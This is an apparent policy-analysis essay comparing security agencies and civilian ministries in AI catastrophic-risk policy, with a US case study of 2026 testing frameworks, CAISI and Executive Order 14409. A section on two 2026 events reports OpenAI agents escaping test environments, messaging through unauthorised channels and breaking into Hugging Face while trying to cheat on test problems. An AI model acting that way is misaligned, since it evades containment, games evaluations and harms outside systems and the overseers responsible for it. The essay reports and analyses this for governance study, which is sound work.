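# National security agencies and civilian ministries in AI and catastrophic-risk policy: a comparison across countries

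## Who the agencies are and how to tell which has more influence

Catastrophic-risk policy is what governments do about events that could kill or harm people on a national or global scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence. Few governments, if any, give the whole subject to one ministry. Health ministries plan for pandemics and defence ministries look after nuclear weapons. AI policy came later, and responsibility for it went to bodies that already had some claim to it. In some countries this was a science or commerce ministry, in others an intelligence agency or the head of government's own staff, and often it was several of these at once. Which of them shapes the policy affects whether the public can read the rules, whether companies have to obey them, and whether anyone outside the secret services can check a developer's claim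 that its model is safe.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments try to learn what these models can do through pre-release testing, in which a government body evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, before the developer releases it. A body that does this and studies the risks of advanced AI is usually called an AI safety institute, though some now have "security" or another word in their titles. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

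### The four kinds of body, and the hybrids

A national security agency is a defence ministry, an armed service, or an intelligence or state security service, such as China's Ministry of State Security. A civilian ministry mainly handles another area, such as commerce, science, health or finance. The US Department of Commerce is an example. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce binding rules for companies. The European Commission acts as a regulator when it applies the EU's AI Act to the developers of large models. The centre of government is the office of the head of government and its coordinating staff, such as the White House or the UK Cabinet Office.

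"Civilian" here describes a ministry's task, not who runs it. A defence ministry therefore counts as a national security agency, even though a civilian politician heads it in most democracies.

Some bodies combine civilian and security roles. The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the US Commerce Department, a civilian ministry, but it decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad, largely for military reasons. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, but much of its work is advising ordinary companies and hospitals. These hybrids make influence harder to measure, because a new power for the commerce ministry may really be a new power for its security staff. It helps more to know where a body's staff came from and whose questions they answer than which department it belongs to.

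### Five signs of influence

Influence is hard to observe directly, but it leaves signs, and five of them are possible to check in most countries:

1. Who drafts the policy. Whoever writes the first text sets the terms, and everyone after that is mostly proposing amendments.
2. Who holds the legal power to decide, which means the power to sign, license, forbid or fine.
3. Who has money and staff.
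4. Who has access to models and secret information.
5. Whose definition of the risk prevails. A model that finds flaws in software can count as an unsafe product, a weapon, or a valuable export, and each description suggests a different ministry.

The signs of influence can point to different agencies. In an invented country, the science ministry drafts a rule banning the release of any frontier model that could help an amateur black out the power grid. Parliament passes it and lets the communications regulator fine offenders and order models off the market. But checking whether a model breaks the rule requires testing it against a realistic copy of the grid's control software, and the list of known weaknesses in that software is secret. Only the signals-intelligence agency has the list, and only its staff have the clearance to read it. So the agency runs the test and tells the regulator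 only whether the model passed or failed.

The ministry has the first sign and the regulator has the second. The third is unclear because the agency employs thirty times as many people as the ministry, but only a dozen of them work on AI, compared with forty at the ministry. The agency has the fourth. On the fifth, the statute refers to harm to the public, which sounds like the ministry's view, but in practice a model counts as dangerous when it fails the agency's test, and the only tests built so far are for the grid. The system looks civilian in the statute, but probably not to an engineer at one of the companies, who has to wait for the agency's one-word answer.

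The outcome of a dispute would settle such a case, whereas adding up the signs does not. For example, the agency might fail a model that the science minister still wants on the market. If the model stays off the market, the agency has more influence, regardless of the statute. But governments seldom let outsiders see such disputes, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the indirect signs.

### What gives one side the advantage

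Defence ministries nearly always have more money than science ministries, but this advantage is easy to overrate. Most of a defence budget pays for soldiers, ships and pensions, and a small office that works only on AI risk can know the subject better than a very large department that spends little time on it.

Secrecy probably matters more. An official without a clearance cannot check a classified claim and must accept or ignore it. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) traces this point to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that subordinates gain power over their superiors by knowing things the superiors do not. It adds a second source of power, political allies outside the executive. An American agency with support in Congress can make overruling it politically damaging for a president.

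Technical skill overlaps with secrecy but is distinct from it, and does not necessarily favour the security agencies. Many of the people who know how to probe frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a civilian institute that hires a few dozen may have more of this skill than a far bigger intelligence agency that cannot. Law can also favour either side. A national security exemption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, keeps defence or security uses outside a civilian law. This shields an agency from the regulator but does not give it the power over companies that the regulator usually has.

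An agency can gain influence by supplying the technical estimates that determine a leader's options, and lose it when others check those estimates. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives an example. In October 1962 most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and they left the details to the Air Force. Its planners proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and, in deference to the Navy, the artillery facing the US base at Guantánamo. The general who commanded the tactical air forces told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness from a narrow strike. That estimate, together with moral objections to a surprise attack, left the naval blockade as the remaining option. But the Air Force had never studied the narrow strike in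 detail, because its planners had classed the missiles as mobile and ruled it out. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble, and put the narrow strike back on the list of options. An AI safety institute outside the intelligence services could in principle check agencies' estimates in the same way.

### Bureaucratic politics

Allison used the crisis to compare three ways of explaining what a government does. The first treats the nation as a single rational person who picks the best means to a goal, and he thought most analysts used it without noticing. The second treats government action as the output of large organisations following their routines. The third, the model of bureaucratic politics, treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials who share power and want different things. He compared this to a chess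 game on a screen, where a viewer who sees only the moves will assume there is one player with one plan, when several players may control different pieces and be bargaining over each move.

Power in this model means effective influence on outcomes. It depends on bargaining advantages such as formal authority, expertise and outside backing, on the skill and will to use them, and on what the other players believe about those advantages and that skill and will. Allison's model implies that "where you stand depends on where you sit". In the American dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the Secretary of the Air Force praised it, as their posts would suggest. One would expect a defence ministry to see AI as a military capability that it must not lose to a rival, and a commerce ministry to see it as an industry. The model also implies that the result will often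 be something nobody intended, and that who acts on an issue will depend a good deal on the established channel for handling it. Jurisdiction can matter even in an emergency. Ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were disputing whose pilot should fly it.

The main objection came quickly, in Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), which pointed out that the president chooses most of the officials involved, decides which of them to listen to, and can move a task to another agency or create a new one for it. Officials also don't always argue for their own agency's interests. In the missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense was among the less warlike advisers, and two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather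 than to a department. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy. Krasner accepted that agencies sometimes make policy by themselves, but only when the president is not paying attention. He also thought the theory was bad for democracy because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy for what the government does.

Bendor and Hammond ask why a president who can appoint and dismiss these people would bargain with them at all. They answer that he must when subordinates have outside support or better information, and otherwise often need not. They also object that the model has so many parts that it is almost impossible to test any one of them. Their distinction between officials who want different things and officials who want the same thing but disagree about how to achieve it fits AI rather well. Two agencies that both want to prevent a catastrophe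 can still disagree bitterly over whether current AI models are dangerous, and in that dispute a convincing test result may give an agency more influence than a bigger budget would.

*Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025), a recent review, sorts the newer research along similar lines, by how centralised decisions are and by what leaders look for when they select officials. Krasner's argument seems stronger on questions that a president or prime minister cares about. Allison's holds up on other questions and on anything the leader cannot check. This makes it harder to compare governments from the outside, since outsiders rely mostly on documents, which Allison warned rarely record the bargaining.

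### Securitisation

Allison describes how officials see different sides of an issue already before them, while securitisation theory explains how something becomes a security issue in the first place. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they allowed for threats in five sectors (military, environmental, economic, societal and political) and shifted attention from the threats themselves to the process by which issues come to be treated as threats. Someone with authority declares that something endangers the survival of the state or the nation and that ordinary rules are too slow to deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts this, exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency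 powers and spending without the usual scrutiny become legitimate. If it does not, the declaration remains only a "securitising move".

The theory appeared earlier in Wæver's chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, which opens by noting that people in the 1980s often used the word "security" but reflected little on it. Desecuritization is the reverse of securitization, the return of an issue to normal politics.

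The theory implies that influence over AI policy should shift when the accepted description of AI changes, even if the technology has not. Once a legislature believes that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival, security agencies seem like the natural choice to lead AI policy because they already work quickly and in secret.

Critics object that this is too narrow, because it concentrates on declarations of danger and can miss the gradual, routine ways in which security agencies gain influence over an issue. They also find it vague about who the audience is and how anyone knows that it has agreed. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu describes such a gradual process in the United States, where defence units try out frontier models, federal agencies seek early access, officials consult company executives, and purchasing rules adapt. No single step looks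 like militarisation or requires a speech to announce it. Davutoğlu worries that classified evaluation will become established before civilian oversight has matured, and that the public will then find the results hard to contest.

The exceptional measure can also be deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects cases in which politicians and companies argued that safety rules would endanger the nation by letting China win the AI race. Abiri thinks the argument fails on its own terms, partly because leads do not last. By the figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. His evidence on whether the argument persuades legislators is mixed. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with supporters warning of defeat by China, but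 the measure never became law. Security language of this kind can also weaken a civilian regulator without helping security agencies, leaving the power with the companies.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) address that last possibility in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy is not. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no government body has agreed on a comparable limit for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own definitions. Their account is hostile, and it gives little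 consideration to the possibility that the catastrophic risks are real. But even if those risks are real, their point about the fifth sign holds: the prevailing definition of the risk may belong to no part of the government.

### Two events of 2026

Two events in 2026 turned these questions into urgent ones, and governments in every country compared here reacted to them.

On April 7 the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software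 that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to large firms and other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) gave a similar account of the decision.

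Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but its announcement presents the restriction and the choice of partners as the company's own decisions. In a later post, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company promised to add more organisations in the US and overseas, and said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. By October it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. For a government without access, this made the fourth sign of influence concrete, because a private company in another country was deciding who could examine the model.

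The second event arose from testing rather than a release. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents running on the models escaped, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding solutions to test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring detected it on July 19, and on July 21 the company said publicly that its models were involved. It called the incident a "warning shot".

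The scale became clear only in late August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to an outside investigation cited in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The two events suit different agencies. A model that can break into almost anything falls within the expertise of an intelligence agency, which has long experience of both attack and defence. Agents that escape from a company's own test look more like an industrial accident, which a regulator with powers to inspect would normally handle. In this case, the outside investigators came from nonprofits rather than from either kind of agency. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief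 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

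## The United States: who tests and oversees frontier models

President Biden's administration founded the American testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST is not a regulator, so the institute could test only what companies chose to show it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

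President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but he kept the AI Safety Institute. That May, his officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the press release left its duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). The department's announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, criticized others' past use of national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.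 A year later, CAISI was restricted in what it could publish for national security reasons.

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a former Anthropic researcher took over as CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down because they were still finishing an executive order.

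### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order on June 2. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three agencies had 60 days to set up a system for testing frontier models. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks. They had to consult several White House officials and, through NIST, the Secretary of Commerce. The system works as follows:

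1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
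5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at that but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

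The order's most important sentence about who holds power is also its least clear. After describing the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results with developers, it assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read literally, this probably means that the director sets the threshold. Most commentators take it to mean that the director decides which models are above it. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican Senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the director decides when the government shares its results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Under all three readings, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but the order does not name NIST or its parent department at this step.

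The order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can jointly look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. CISA must issue binding instructions for defending civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, in some cases including covered frontier models. NIST's only task is to advise on the benchmark and the framework. The order provides no new money for any of this work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically ask for any for the clearinghouse.

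Every step for developers is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing section to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This concedes less than it appears to, because compulsory licensing would have needed authority from a statute, as Just Security pointed out, and the order does not invoke one.

### The May draft and NSPM-11

The signed order replaced a draft that Trump dropped in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. It also left the Secretary of Commerce out of the list of people to consult. The signed order added the Secretary, so CAISI's parent department gained a little, though only the right to be consulted. The Next Web's *Trump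 quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90 days of testing as mandatory. This is doubtful, because BGR's comparison does not list a change from mandatory to voluntary testing, which would have been the biggest difference.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order covers models that companies are about to release, while the memorandum mainly covers the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. Under the memorandum, they must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the head of the federal personnel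 office but not the Commerce Secretary.

Some of the memorandum's provisions overlap with CAISI's work. Within 120 days, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, had to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The NSA's AI Security Center had to help build partnerships with willing companies, which could include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and running joint exercises in which testers play the part of attackers. The memorandum also replaced one that Biden issued in 2024, which had made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for developers on voluntary testing. CAISI still describes itself as that contact, so developers in the summer of 2026 could reasonably have been unsure which office to approach.

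### CAISI is told to stop publishing

About a week after the signing, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and advise other agencies. According to the Hindustan Times, the order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

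The ban was not complete. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8, and NIST (2026) released the findings on July 17. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of its kind when it was released in June. Its hacking ability roughly matched that of an Anthropic model released in February, putting it about four months behind. Because the report covered a foreign competitor's model, it gave the public no information about new American models before their release.

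CAISI was still issuing guidance in the autumn, including a NIST draft on how to measure "uplift" from AI, with comments open until February 22, 2027. Later accounts that it has stopped publishing are therefore only partly right, though test results for the models most Americans use are missing.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, an official said the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day, White House staff briefed invited companies on it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026) in Fortune. CBS News found that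 the framework was still unpublished on September 10, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on October 13.

Most public information about the framework comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on people briefed at those meetings. By their account, a covered model is closed, meaning that only its developer can modify it, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

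If this account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers "national security risks", which is broader than hacking and could include biological weapons, though outsiders can't tell whether it does. It also spreads the review across the administration, whereas the order singled out the NSA's director. That probably gives more influence to whoever coordinates the reviewers, in practice the White House.

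The framework also excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Staff of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open models, attended the meetings. The exclusion has a practical justification, since a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to send its model to the NSA for a month. But CAISI's measurement suggests that anyone could download an open model with comparable hacking skill within a few months of the closed models' release. The time that early testing gains is valuable mainly if infrastructure operators use it to repair their systems.

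The NSA wanted more than the framework offered. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. "Access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or using the model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

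The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. It was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. The agency thus both examines these models and uses the abilities it examines. This gives it reason to learn exactly how dangerous a model is, but less reason to want the flaws the model finds made public.

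### Whether the testing is voluntary

Events in June made some observers doubt that a developer could refuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which led to their withdrawal from public use. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI received permission for a broad release on July 8.

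In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that the government can now decide which models reach the public and when, and that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it objects to a power without published criteria, disclosure or a clear route to the courts. As an example of possible abuse, it imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election while refusing the Democrats.

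The worry is not purely partisan. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the order was really a compulsory approval system from the start and that June's events proved it. There is strong evidence that the administration could delay a release that summer, but weaker evidence that the order had much to do with it. The framework did not yet exist when GPT-5.6 came out, and the pressure came from export controls and a direct request. The Congressional Research Service describes the opposite danger, that developers may decline to take part, or that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short to catch a risk. Both problems could exist at once, because the White House can stop a particular model when it is alarmed, but at other times no developer is required to submit one.

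### The Super Intelligence Force and the October guidance

In September, Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to do the same in most official documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but gained no new powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's primary point of contact and as the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, particularly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The benchmark in the June order, by contrast, is classified.

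On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members he named were the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the director of the federal personnel office, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists these three as leaders alongside Clayton. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

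The reporting line suggests that the force mainly benefits the president's own staff rather than the intelligence agencies. Two of its four named leaders run civilian bodies. Clayton, whose confirmation hearing as intelligence director was in mid-July, is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump said the force was meant to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests. A week earlier, leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their systems from accidentally hacking into others.

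CAISSI had a modest success on October 16, when it joined the NSA's security centre and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions and get around the controls on them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes practices for five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices for developers include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notifying the government. CAISSI based the document on NIST's existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents and its own experience of testing frontier models securely. Its two partners had outranked it in June, and the June order barely addresses loss of control, the subject of the new practices.

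The centre's position remained unsettled after that. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), also found that the centre had no permanent leader. The replacement director named in April had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

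### Who should do the testing

The case for the security agencies rests mostly on their skill and secret knowledge. The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of hacking expertise, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs. It also knows things about foreign hackers and military networks that a civilian office cannot easily learn. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, Defense One reported in *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Inside the administration, Cairncross and Bessent have pushed hardest for this approach.

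OpenAI disagrees about who should lead. In June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the centre could already do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI and others have also argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency. OpenAI has an interest in this outcome, because a tester that cannot delay a product would constrain it less than an intelligence agency whose verdict might. Still, the claim about CAISI's skill is plausible, since the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with it on evaluations. The NSA can lend its hacking expertise to a civilian tester, so that expertise is a stronger reason to involve the agency than to leave it in charge.

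Responsibility for publication is harder to share. Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, as far as possible, publishing. He argued that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in its models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. A detailed report on a new model's hacking capabilities may also help hackers. That is a reason to withhold some details, at least until defenders have made repairs, but not to hide whether a model passed or what the criteria were. When the Wall Street Journal asked about the June instruction, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

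People who distrust both the White House and the companies worry about independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief showed that the administration was turning model safety into a matter of secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set the policy. Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that a small office may get more attention and perhaps more money if it is close to the president.

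That reply has some force, since an independent tester is not much use if everyone ignores it. But being close to the White House has risks, as in April, when it removed a director within days. Putting the tester in a civilian agency does not guarantee independence from industry either. CAISI's own list of tasks includes guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which fits poorly with its role as a safety examiner.

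The strongest argument for a civilian tester may be that hacking is only one of the risks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, though many others are sceptical. CAISSI's remit already includes biological and chemical risks, where the NSA, which specialises in signals intelligence, has no obvious advantage. The Energy Department is another option. Its national laboratories have scientists who work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and secure buildings for classified tests. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that evaluations of such risks could go to the Energy Department, the military or the intelligence agencies. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing would slow innovation no matter who did it.

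### The Treasury and California

The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. Two months later his department had the lead on the clearinghouse and a joint lead on the benchmark and the framework. Bessent later described the model's abilities as a "step function change". This case complicates the theory of securitisation. As the theory describes, officials came to see AI as a security threat and power moved, but some of it went to a finance ministry because the threat was to banks and the finance minister acted first. The Treasury may have been given more legal tasks than it could carry out. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work or how many people they had.

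Neither the Treasury nor the NSA can fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model. Binding rules on frontier developers come from the states, above all California, where many of the companies have their headquarters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a legal power that CAISI lacks. However, the law does not require companies to let the state test their models, so California does not have CAISI's access to them.

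The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from making such rules. After Congress declined to override state AI laws, including in the defence bill of December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that relied on federal agencies to set standards that would displace the state laws. Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025) questions whether the agencies have the authority to do so. States have continued to act, and on November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit treats the attack as a company's failure to protect the public, and a court may require OpenAI to produce evidence that no voluntary framework would reveal.

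### The five signs of influence

The centre of government appears to have had the most influence over the drafting of the June order. Cairncross's office, which has only a few dozen staff, reportedly wrote much of it. Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, and Sacks intervened to delay an earlier version. The National Security Council's cyber staff, who would traditionally coordinate such a document, seem to have played only a minor role.

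Legal power over frontier models is divided among federal agencies and California. The NSA's director has a formal role in deciding which models count as covered, but developers can decline to submit them. The Commerce Department took the federal action that removed models from the market, using export controls. California has binding rules and a court case but no role in federal testing.

The security agencies together have far more money and staff than CAISI, which has $10 million a year. But their combined size is a poor measure of what each agency can do. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Trump gave it these new tasks.

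The NSA has the advantage in secret information and will probably have it in testing, because its experts help write the classified benchmark. Its access to models is less certain. During the export control dispute, a decision elsewhere in the government temporarily cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5, which it was using. CAISSI still has its agreements with developers.

The definition of risk that prevailed in June was that of the cyber officials, who consider a model dangerous if it can hack. The October guidance added the risk of agents escaping human control, but only as a matter for voluntary practice. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and describes the technology mainly as a race that America must win.

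Outsiders could see that Cairncross won the dispute over publication. CAISI had the support of OpenAI and a Republican senator, but the White House backed Cairncross, and CAISI's reports on new American models stopped. This fits Krasner's argument that presidents choose which officials to listen to better than it fits the idea that the NSA defeated the Commerce Department. The NSA gained a good deal in 2026 because the president's staff included it in the order, and they could also remove it.

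## The United States: military purchasing and export controls

A government can also set AI policy by refusing to buy from a developer whose terms it dislikes, or by requiring a licence before the developer serves foreigners. Neither requires a testing framework or a regulation. The Trump administration did both to Anthropic within four months in 2026. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) excluded the company from its contracts, and the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

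### The contract terms

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin issued it in August, after the government had filed its internal records.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

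Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. According to Lin, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

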